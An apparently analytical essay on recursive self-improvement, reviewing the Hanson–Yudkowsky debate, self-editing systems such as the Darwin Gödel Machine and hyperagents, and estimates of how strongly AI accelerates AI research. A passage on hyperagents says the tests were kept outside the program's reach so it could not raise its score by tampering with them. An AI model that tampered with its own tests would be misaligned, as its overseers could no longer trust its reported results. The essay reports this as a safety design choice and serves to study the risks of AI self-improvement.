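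The reply also doesn't cover steps that take time but involve no optimising, such as waiting for an experiment to finish. Suppose each improvement needs one day of thought and nine days of experiments. If the program learns to think infinitely fast, an improvement takes nine days instead of ten, and progress speeds up by only 11%. Yudkowsky would answer that a better thinker needs fewer experiments, because people make poor use of the data they already have. That may be true, but then the gain depends on how many experiments better thinking can save, not on how much of its code the program can rewrite.

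So even if the second premise is entirely correct, we can infer little about growth from it, because it concerns which parts of a system do the optimising, while the speed of growth depends on which parts are bottlenecks.

### Whether a better program is better at improving itself

In *Eliezer's Meta-Level Determinism*, Hanson objected to the third premise. He wrote that a system fully able to change its own meta level need not have "anything like the wisdom to usefully make such changes". Anyone can edit the code of a free chess program, for example, but few people could make it play better.

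Yudkowsky agreed with Hanson that access to its own code is not enough for a weak program, as his remark about the chimpanzee shows. In their debate, he expected the loop to close fully only when an AI understood AI theory well enough to rewrite the standard textbook on it. The two men disagreed about what would happen once a program had the necessary understanding.

Hanson returned to the question in his 2011 essay *The Betterness Explosion*. He imagines someone who discovers a grand theory of betterness and uses it to become healthier, richer, sexier and better organised, and also to improve the theory itself. After a few rounds, the person might start a better business, win elections or raise a better army, and could end up ruling the world, so it would be important for them to be nice.

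The story is silly because nobody expects such a theory to exist. "Better" describes how well things suit us, and what makes a joke better has little to do with what makes an army better. Hanson argued that people use "intelligent" in much the same way, to describe a person, company or machine with many useful mental abilities, and that improving many different abilities at once is very hard. He made an exception for removing an artificial handicap, since someone who recovers from a drug that made thinking almost impossible gets better at nearly everything.

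Hanson's later book *The Age of Em* describes the scenario he doubted, in a passage that Luke Muehlhauser quoted in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (2016). In that scenario, a single AI system and a small team, with resources tiny on a global scale, find one big innovation in the system's architecture and apply it. According to the essay, Hanson thought this unlikely because one innovation would have to improve a wide range of abilities at once.

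A reader objected that the comparison was unfair because different kinds of thinking, unlike good tea, good cars and good planets, might share a mechanism, and improving it would improve them all. Progress in language models has since provided some support for this objection. Training these models with more data and computing power made them better at translation, programming and mathematics together, the kind of broad gain that Hanson considered rare. However, these gains took many people years of work and enormous spending, so they are not much evidence for a single insight that a small team could exploit in weeks.

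A self-improving program only needs to become better at improving AI programs. But that takes several skills, including having ideas, writing code, designing experiments and judging the results, and a program that falls behind in one of them may gain little from getting better at the others.

A program can often recognise a mind better than its own, because it needs only a clock to find out which of two programs finishes a calculation sooner. Another of Hanson's readers doubted that a program could do this. The doubt is more serious where there is no quick test, such as in choosing which line of research to follow for the next five years.

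Some people in the 2008 discussion thought that an AI might be able to build a better successor even if it couldn't understand and rewrite itself. One reader answered that if a program can write a better AI, it makes no difference whether anyone calls the result the same program.

That answer makes the third premise easier to defend, since a program does not have to understand its own workings to set off a chain of improvements. But it also makes the argument's conclusion less distinctive. If "self" doesn't matter, a company whose engineers use one AI model to build the next is already in the same kind of loop, and the day a program first edits its own code need not be a turning point.

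### What self-editing programs have achieved

Eurisko was an early test of the third premise, because a better rule for inventing rules should have led to better rules of every kind. Lenat used the program to design fleets for the science-fiction war game Traveller, and won the national tournament with them in 1981 and 1982. But he had weeded out bad ideas himself, and took about 60% of the credit for the first win. The program's improvements did not set off a lasting chain of further ones. In 1984 Lenat turned to Cyc, a project in which people entered common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand.

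In 2023 Eric Zelikman and three colleagues ran a more direct test with what they called the self-taught optimizer. They started with a short program that asks a language model for improved versions of another program and keeps the best one. Then they ran it on its own code. They scored each version by how well it improved other programs, so they were measuring improvement in the improver.

With the language model GPT-4, the score rose over a few rounds, and the final improver also beat the original on new tasks. With the weaker GPT-3.5, the score fell, even though that model could rewrite the improver just as freely, much as Hanson's remark about wisdom would suggest. The researchers noted that the process was not full recursive self-improvement, because the language model never changed.

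Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) improves programs in a similar way, but mostly works on other people's problems. It keeps a collection of candidate programs, uses Google's Gemini models to suggest changes, and scores the results automatically. One of its discoveries produced a 23% speedup in a calculation used to train Gemini, which cut total training time by about 1%. Since AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, it had sped up the training of the models it depends on. But the saving was small and happened once, like that of the compiler that speeds up its own code.

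Zhang and colleagues built the Darwin Gödel Machine to let a program keep editing itself for longer. It starts with one coding agent, which is a language model with tools for reading, writing and running code. At first there are only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. Each round has four steps:

- The system picks an agent from an archive of all the working agents so far, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
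- The agent reads the records of its own attempts at a set of programming tasks and proposes a new feature for itself.
- It writes the feature into a copy of its own code.
- The system tests the copy, and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

The archive keeps agents that score poorly, because a feature that seems useless may help a descendant many rounds later. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, up from 20.0% at the start. On Polyglot, which has tasks in several programming languages, it solved 30.7%, up from 14.2%. The agents had given themselves better editing tools, ways of handling long documents and a procedure for reviewing their own solutions.

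In a comparison run, the original agent made all the changes, rather than later, better ones, and the results were worse. This is indirect evidence that the later agents were better at improving agents.

The design depends on the third premise. Editing an agent's code is a programming task, so an agent that gets better at programming should get better at editing itself. Some of the same researchers later pointed out that getting better at writing poetry would not have the same effect. Even for programming agents, the link is unreliable. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes a successor called the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by how well its whole line of descendants performs. Its designers had found that an agent's own score was often a poor guide to how much its descendants would improve.

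The Darwin Gödel Machine also had a protected level in the old sense, because people wrote a fixed set of instructions for how the agent should look for its next improvement. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) replaced those instructions with a procedure that the program can edit. A hyperagent is a single program with one part that does the task and another that edits both parts. The editing part starts with a one-sentence instruction to modify any part of the code. Adding a separate program to improve the editor would only have moved the fixed part up a level, as in the chair workshop's tower of improvers.

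The table compares the five programs.

| Program | What it can change | What stays fixed | Measured gain | Was the new version better at improving? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurisko (about 1980) | Its rules, including rules for making rules | A small core of code | Two tournament wins, with Lenat's help | Not measured |
| Self-taught optimizer (2023) | The program that improves programs | Language model, measure of success | Higher score with GPT-4, lower with GPT-3.5 | Yes with GPT-4, over a few rounds |
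| AlphaEvolve (2025) | Code for the problem at hand | Most of its search procedure, the scoring | 1% less training time for Gemini | Not shown |
| Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) | The agent's tools and ways of working | Language model, tests, choice of parents, instructions for finding improvements | 20% to 50% on SWE-bench | Indirectly in programming, not in a new subject |
| Hyperagents (2026) | The same, and its own editing procedure | Language model, tests, number of rounds, usually choice of parents | 8% to 27% on Polyglot | Yes, in a new subject |

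On programming, being able to edit the editing procedure brought no clear advantage, since the Darwin Gödel Machine made similar gains. The difference appeared in other subjects, when Zhang and colleagues gave the hyperagents two jobs at once, predicting whether an AI conference had accepted a research paper and writing the reward signals from which a simulated four-legged robot learns to move.

On paper review, the final hyperagents were correct about 71% of the time. The first version scored 0% because its answers were not in the required format, so measuring from 0% exaggerates the progress. Random guessing would have scored about 50%. A better comparison is an existing review program written by people, which scored 63%.

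The robot task gives a cleaner measure of what self-editing adds. The hyperagents' score rose from 0.060 to 0.372 when the part that makes edits could also improve, but only to 0.213 when the original version of that part made all the changes, so self-editing roughly doubled the gain. However, a Darwin Gödel Machine whose instructions people had rewritten for these subjects reached 0.348, and the difference between that score and the hyperagents' 0.372 could be chance.

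### A direct test of the ability to improve

Zhang and colleagues also separately measured the ability to improve agents. They froze the editing part of a program, gave it 50 attempts to produce a better agent for a task it had never worked on, and recorded how much the best agent improved on the starting one. The task was to mark solutions to mathematical Olympiad problems with one of four grades.

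| Editing part | Part that does the task | Typical gain after 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0 points |
| Original | From earlier hyperagent runs | 10 points |
| From earlier hyperagent runs | Original | 62 points |
| From earlier hyperagent runs | From earlier hyperagent runs | 63 points |

Each point is one percentage point of agreement with expert markers. Nearly all of the benefit came from the editing part. By contrast, agents from the earlier runs of the Darwin Gödel Machine produced about zero gain, so what they had learned about their old subjects did not help them improve in this one.

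This is the best evidence so far that a program can become better at improving programs in general. The hyperagents had written tools for themselves that their designers hadn't asked for, including a record of every version's score and a memory for conclusions about what had worked. In one note from the paper-review task, a hyperagent wrote that a recent change had "over-corrected". The program had begun to accept 94% of papers, and its accuracy had dropped from 61% to 52%. It then wrote stricter criteria for rejection. It still made bad changes to itself, but it had become better at detecting them, using a test that it couldn't alter.

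The size of the gain is harder to interpret. The Olympiad task also started at 0% because answers were wrongly formatted, and picking one of the four grades at random would score about 25%. The experienced editors had already encountered this fault in paper review, so some of the 63 points may come from a useful habit of checking the format rather than from general knowledge of how to improve a system.

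The lead also didn't last in a longer experiment. After 200 rounds, hyperagents with earlier experience reached 64% and those without it reached 61%, a difference small enough to be chance. The experienced hyperagents reached about the same level, but sooner. This looks like the chair workshop using a better testing method to find the good glues quickly, then having few left to find.

Zhang and colleagues report that progress levels off within a few hundred rounds in all their settings. They suggest the fixed tasks and tests may be the cause. The unchanged language model could also be a cause, because every idea for a change has to come from it.

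Another experiment let the program rewrite the rule for choosing parents, which had previously been fixed. The program started with random choice and soon rediscovered a standard method for balancing proven candidates against untried ones. The average score on paper review and robotics was 0.43 with random choice, 0.49 with the program's own rule and 0.53 with the rule designed by people. These differences could also be due to chance, but they don't suggest that a program improves faster whenever more of it can change.

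Zhang and colleagues do not claim to have shown self-accelerating improvement. They write that "every implemented system has some fixed boundary" and that hyperagents move this boundary outward. They kept the tests outside the boundary partly for safety, so that the program could not raise its score by tampering with them.

### One quantity instead of two kinds

Yudkowsky was right that the labels "object-level" and "meta-level" no longer separate innovations cleanly in programs that improve themselves. When a coding agent gives itself a better tool for editing files, it solves more of its tasks and also becomes better at editing its own code. The tool is both an object-level and a meta-level innovation, so there is no point in arguing about which it is.

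But one can still ask how much the tool speeds up the next improvement. It might have no effect if the agent was already editing files well enough but lacked good ideas. Feedback strength measures this effect for a system's improvements as a whole, and it can take any value after the two levels have merged.

Suppose a program does all its own research, so every improvement to it also improves the system doing the research. Its growth can still slow, hold steady or accelerate, depending on its feedback strength. Say it improves by 10% a month at first. If its feedback strength is 0.5, its growth rate halves by the time it is four times as good. If feedback strength is 1, it keeps improving by 10% a month. If feedback strength is 1.2, growth accelerates, but the rate doubles only when the program is 32 times as good.

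The merging argument's three premises are reasons for adding λ to φ, but they don't give the value of φ, which accounts for the difference between a feedback strength of 1.8 for chips and −1.1 for the US economy.

This also means that some past data remain a guide. Curves of output over time do not, because they depend on how many people were doing research and how fast they could think. But Bloom and colleagues estimated φ by comparing improvement with the research that produced it, which is roughly the chart Yudkowsky wanted.

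But their figures come from human researchers, and a better mind may not be equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones. Yudkowsky remarked in the 2008 debate that nobody tries to replace one human with four chimpanzees. If AI programs produce better ideas, not just more of them, estimates from human research could be far too low. Estimates from AI research would be a better guide.

The experiment with the frozen editors comes close to the right kind of measurement. To estimate the feedback strength from it, researchers would need to test a series of successive versions, not just an early and a late one, and measure each version's improvement on a scale that doesn't stop at 100%. They would also need to give every version the same amount of computing power. Zhang and colleagues counted attempts instead, and a later hyperagent could consult its language model more often in each attempt,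 so part of its advantage may have come from using more computing power.

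## How strongly AI systems feed back into AI research

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much their models contribute to research. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues used such figures to make a first estimate of how strongly AI systems feed back into AI research.

In the model, A is algorithmic efficiency, which is higher when a company needs less computing power to train an AI system to a given level of ability. By one measure, A rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.

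A affects its own growth along two paths. One is the spillover exponent φ. The other runs through the AI models. Better algorithms make them more capable, and more capable models do more of the research or help people do it faster. Feedback strength is then

φ + λ × e × s

Here s is how much capability rises with A, e is how much research effort rises with capability, and λ is the exponent on research effort, as before. The threshold for self-sustaining acceleration is again 1.

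### A first estimate

Cunningham and colleagues measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of dozens of tests into one score. The scale is arbitrary. It fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to Globaia, a website that charts AI progress.

Each doubling of the computing power used to train a model adds about 4.5 points to its score. Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency does the same, so s, the number of points gained when the natural logarithm of A rises by 1, is about 6.5.

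They did not need λ and φ separately. As long as φ is below 1, feedback strength is above 1 exactly when

λ/(1−φ) × e × s > 1

In Jones's formula, λ/(1−φ) is the long-run growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency, the staff of the leading companies and the world's stock of AI chips have each roughly tripled every year, so the ratio is about 1. This means e must exceed 1/6.5, so one more point on the index must raise research effort by more than about 15%.

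At that threshold, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds 4.5 points, which doubles research effort. This is just enough to keep efficiency doubling at the same pace.

One estimate of how close AI research is to the threshold of 15% per point starts from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies at the time did not clearly show that AI made engineers any faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and in 2026 Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below the threshold.

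Whitfill and Cunningham, who co-wrote the paper, describe this calibration as "very loose". The result depends heavily on how fast algorithms have been improving. The paper lists other estimates, from 2.5-fold a year for the first stage of training the largest models to tenfold for the whole process. The threshold rises to 18% with 2.5-fold progress and falls to 7%, below the estimate of 9%, with tenfold progress. However, tenfold progress fits the index badly, because it alone would have added 15 points a year. Before October 2025, Anthropic's models gained about that much from better algorithms and more computing power combined.

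The fourfold gain is probably too high. Staff reported it about their own work, in a report on a different model (Claude Mythos Preview) from the one that supplied the 16 points. It also covers only people's work, which is one input to research. In one older estimate, salaries made up about a third of the cost of training a model. If people count for a third of research effort, making them four times as productive raises the total only 1.6-fold, or 3% for each of the 16 points.

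However, 9% is an average over the whole period, and Cunningham and colleagues think the return is rising. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did.

The value of s is also less certain than it looks, because many algorithmic improvements help mainly in very large training runs. In an extreme version of the model, better algorithms stop helping once A has caught up with the amount of training compute, so a company with a fixed number of chips would stop making progress no matter how good its research was. But researchers may have found such algorithms only because they kept getting more chips. With a fixed number, they might look for other kinds.

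### What a loop below the threshold does

Feedback that is too weak to sustain acceleration can still make progress much faster. AI companies keep adding staff and chips, so progress doesn't depend on feedback alone. If each point of progress speeds up research enough to add another 0.56 of a point, that 0.56 adds another 0.31, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 points. Progress eventually runs about 2.3 times as fast as it would without feedback, and then stays at that pace.

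The 0.56 figure is the product of the three numbers in Cunningham and colleagues' estimate (1 × 0.087 × 6.5). The table shows what other values would mean if staff, chips and training compute kept growing at their old rates.

| Rise in research effort over the 16 points | Per point | Product | Eventual pace of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 3% | 0.19 | 1.2 times as fast |
| 2-fold | 4% | 0.28 | 1.4 times as fast |
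| 4-fold | 9% | 0.56 | 2.3 times as fast |
| 8-fold | 13% | 0.84 | 6.4 times as fast |
| 12-fold | Just over 15% | 1.01 | Keeps accelerating |

In the first four rows, AI causes a growth effect only while the outside inputs keep growing, and progress would slow if they stopped growing. A company that had doubled its pace could be in the third row or on its way to the fourth or fifth, and its results would look much the same for a while.

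### Which advances feed back

AI models could become very good at research on algorithms without becoming equally good at other work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help with such research, from broad capabilities, which raise economic output. The condition for acceleration depends only on narrow capabilities.

Suppose the narrow loop has a feedback strength of 1.2, so algorithms improve faster and faster, but each 1% rise in A shrinks the benefit that broad skills get from a further rise by 0.3%. Subtracting 0.3 from 1.2 gives 0.9, and because this is below 1, broad skills improve more and more slowly while algorithms accelerate. This could happen if broad skills depended on data from the outside world that better algorithms can't supply.

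A survey of more than 5,000 executives suggests a similar gap today. Nine out of ten reported that AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years, though this may also reflect how slowly firms adopt new technology.

Even narrow progress can stall if AI improves only part of the process. Suppose training has two steps whose computing costs add up, so that

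1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

where A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two steps. If both start at 1, A is 0.5. Now let AI improve only the second step. When A₂ reaches 10, A is 0.91, and when A₂ reaches 100, A is 0.99. Even if the second step became free, A would only reach 1, twice its starting value.

Improving A₂ by 1% raises A by 0.5% when A₂ is 1, but by only 0.09% once A₂ has reached 10. An early burst of progress is therefore weak evidence of how far progress will go. Cunningham and colleagues call such a burst a growth spurt, and it ends unless AI also starts to improve the first step.

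The table applies these ideas to five kinds of advance. A kernel is a small program that does the basic calculations on a chip.

| Advance | Does it feed back into AI research? | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Faster kernels | Yes, by making training and experiments cheaper | A low ceiling: a kernel that runs at 50% efficiency can only double |
| Better training methods | Yes, by raising A directly | No ceiling in sight after a 700-fold gain, but some methods need more chips or data |
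| Research coding | Yes, while researchers are waiting for code | Other steps, once code is cheap |
| Experiment design | Yes, by saving experiments that would have failed | Slow and expensive to check, so harder to train for |
| Customer-facing skills | Mostly through revenue, which pays for chips and staff | The time it takes to sell products and build data centres |

AI helps most today with writing code, generating training data and launching training runs, partly because a computer can check the results quickly. Epoch AI rated 62 research and engineering tasks at the leading companies, and Globaia's summary of the results shows AI already leading in these three areas. People still choose what to work on and how to divide computing power, and AI only helps them think. If making good choices becomes the main limit on research, gains in coding will matter less and less.

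### Returns to research on algorithms

According to Cunningham and colleagues, studies by Ege Erdil and co-authors and by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson found that φ is below 1 for AI software too. If AI did all the research, progress would accelerate only if λ/(1−φ) exceeded 1.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated this ratio for three areas of AI research and got central values between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, worked out what such values would imply. The paper has 22 authors, including AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior researchers and executives at OpenAI and Anthropic.

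Across the three areas, λ averages 1.40 and φ averages −0.01, so feedback strength after full automation would be 1.39. Each doubling of software quality would take 76% as long as the one before. If the first took 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months. Less than two months later, the equation would give infinite software quality, so it must stop holding by then.

The 90% intervals around these estimates are wide. They run from 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2 for the three areas, and only the third excludes a slowdown. At 0.7, the bottom of the first range, with φ unchanged, each doubling would take about a fifth longer than the one before, and nine doublings would take about eight years instead of 17 months.

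A λ of 1.40 is suspiciously high. It means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the flow of discoveries, even though some researchers must be duplicating each other's work. A likely explanation, which Chan and colleagues also raise as a general problem, is that computing power grew quickly over the same years, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from having more chips. If so, the true ratio is lower when the number of chips is fixed.

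Correcting other errors could raise the ratio. Most estimates leave out improvements after the first stage of training and better tools for using the finished model. They also treat a more capable model as equivalent to more researchers rather than better ones. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting how many people published papers, which could bias the result in either direction.

Chan and colleagues conclude that the evidence is preliminary but consistent with an intelligence explosion. They judge that AI's contribution hasn't yet reached the threshold, though newer systems are probably getting close. They base this judgment on the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, so the two papers aren't independent evidence for it.

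### Experiments, coordination and time

Research on AI needs experiments as well as ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

Whether this would stop an explosion depends on how large the experiments have to be. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power. According to Chan and colleagues' summary, the limited data suggest that better software alone could not cause an explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms wouldn't solve this, because they reduce the computing power needed for experiments and final runs by the same proportion. But researchers can already predict some results of large runs from very small ones, and better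 predictions would ease this constraint. Cunningham and colleagues call Whitfill and Wu's findings on substituting researchers for computing power inconclusive.

An experiment by METR gives more direct evidence on what extra AI labour achieves. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. Human contributors need about $2,500 worth of work for each 1% of improvement. The agents found their first improvements much more cheaply, but after spending a few thousand dollars they had used up the easy improvements and almost stopped making progress. This is only one task, and the agents' results come from a single run, but it suggests that running agents for longer adds little to research.

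Running more of them at once may not help much either. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading company's computing power could support the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, if expert-level AI took no more computation to run than today's models. They divided the amount of text that OpenAI's chips can generate in a day by the amount a model produces on a day-long research task. The estimate covers only the number of workers, not whether there is useful work for all of them.

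In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that models are becoming central to building their successors but expects friction to keep progress closer to linear than exponential. He argues that a researcher gains a lot from three or four agents and that some people can manage 30 or 40, but that few could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Agents built on the same model also tend to try similar solutions. In the idea equation, λ would fall as companies added more agents.

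Lambert also thinks that the research AI can automate is too narrow. Agents are good at improving a single score, while the best researchers get many ideas to work together in one model. In the last stages of training, for example, he says that over 90% of the difficulty lies in gaining the last 1 to 3% of performance without making the model worse at something else. His third friction, which he considers minor, is people's control over money and computing power.

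These arguments are strongest against a sudden takeoff with today's methods. They are weaker as a forecast, because models might also learn to divide up work and choose research directions. Lambert expects models to fall short at those tasks, but his evidence is his experience of building models rather than measurements.

The largest training runs can last three months or more, which sets a minimum time between model generations unless companies find ways to improve a model without retraining it.

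### What the companies report

Almost all the data on automated research come from AI companies. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the companies' data releases voluntary and "patchy", and finds the existing evidence insufficient for forecasting. The table lists the main figures for 2026, all self-reported.

| Company | What it reported | What it measures |
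|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI's share of approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026 | Who writes the code |
| Anthropic | Code merged per engineer per day rose about 8-fold between 2024 and mid-2026 | Amount of code |
| Anthropic | Claude's choice of the next research step beat people's 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for its 2025 models | Research judgement |
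| Anthropic | Work that Claude leads rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August | Who does the research |
| OpenAI | Coding models' share of research computing power rose 100-fold in six months | Spending on AI labour |

The code figures are the weakest evidence about how strongly AI systems feed back into AI research. Eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as many discoveries, especially if code wasn't what limited research.

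OpenAI's 100-fold rise must have begun from a share of 1% or less, because no share can exceed 100%. The rise shows that the company considers AI labour worth paying for. If research effort has grown this quickly without an equally large rise in discoveries, the return to research has fallen, and the threshold for acceleration is higher than 15%.

The figure of 26% covers more of the research process than the others. Anthropic divided the making of its models into 378 kinds of task and had Claude rate how much of each it did. Claude leads a task when it does most of the work after a general request and a person approves the result. The share that Claude led rose from 1% in March to 3%, 12%, 14%, 22% and finally 26%. None of the work was fully automated. Claude's ratings matched those of staff exactly in 59% of cases, while two members of staff agreed exactly in only 35%.

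If the remaining 74% of the work went no faster, finishing the 26% instantly would make research only about 1.35 times as fast. Claude also helps with most of the rest, so the true effect could be larger, but the index doesn't measure by how much.

Surveys try to measure this feedback directly, with mixed success. METR (2026) reviewed the survey behind a risk report that Anthropic published in February, and concluded that it provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. In an update on its experiment with software developers, METR (2026) reported that 30 to 50% of them had kept some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to do them without AI. The experiment therefore misses the tasks where AI helps most, and probably underestimates AI's effect.

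Even a correct figure for staff productivity would not show how much faster the whole company moves. When its staff reported the fourfold gain, Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall pace would take a productivity gain about ten times larger, or roughly fortyfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that progress would double if researchers worked only about five times as fast. These estimates differ by a factor of eight, so the link between staff productivity and overall progress remains very uncertain.

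Anthropic's estimates of its own speedup rose during the year but stayed below a doubling. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the company estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times in its Claude Opus 5.5 report and about 1.7 times in its Haiku 5.5 report.

### An outside look at Anthropic

The first detailed outside measurement appeared on 5 November 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's researchers worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with access to internal data, the scores of unreleased models and interviews with staff. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

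The main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. On that index, Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and have gained about 29 a year since, which is 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed about 80% of the current speedup to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty.

Others had been more doubtful about earlier results. The technology writer Ramez Naam reported that Claude Mythos Preview's score looked less impressive after he used Claude to convert it to the scale of Epoch's public scores. However, the score of one older model on his chart doesn't match the public figure. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* raised the possibility that a jump in Anthropic's results came from an unusually large increase in training compute, which the company could not repeat. METR is confident that faster growth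 in training compute was not the cause. thezvi accepts that the public models alone could show a single jump with Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate. The strong evidence for a steeper line comes from the scores of unreleased models, which few people outside the company can check.

METR cautioned that the index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in other work. In Cunningham and colleagues' terms, it mostly measures narrow capabilities. METR also noted that the earlier period may have been unusually slow for Anthropic. Adding other companies' models to the trend lowers the speedup to 1.4 times, although METR thinks this could be too low if those companies tuned their earlier models to such tests.

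Readers also have to take much of METR's report on trust, because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a statement, reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that publishing the causes of the speedup would risk giving others "a roadmap" for going faster. He promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis in the following weeks. METR's report is also not fully independent of the model described above, because Cunningham and Whitfill worked on both.

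METR found that most of the speedup came from AI helping researchers. AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. In informal polls reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic staff said the newest internal model made them 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered the polls very weak evidence.

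Even taken literally, they don't imply self-sustaining acceleration. At the rates METR measured, Anthropic's best model in October 2026 was very roughly 39 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A 12-fold gain over 39 points is about 6% per point, which is further below the threshold than the earlier estimate of 9%.

The measured pace of progress gives a similar answer if that pace has levelled off. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project calculated from METR's figures that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. A loop in which each point brings another 0.41 would eventually produce the same speedup, and it too requires about 6% a point. The inputs are so rough that this agreement may be luck. More importantly, the pace may still be rising, in which case the loop could be much stronger, because a stronger loop would also have passed through 1.7.

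METR's data don't yet show whether the speedup was a single jump or whether each gain speeds up the next. In the first case, if the new pace holds, progress in 2027 will equal about two years' progress at the old rate. In the second, it will equal four to five years' progress, according to the AI Futures Project's model. METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data to further progress over the next 12 months. But it said it was not confident in that conclusion, and it had changed its mind about the obstacles several times during the investigation.
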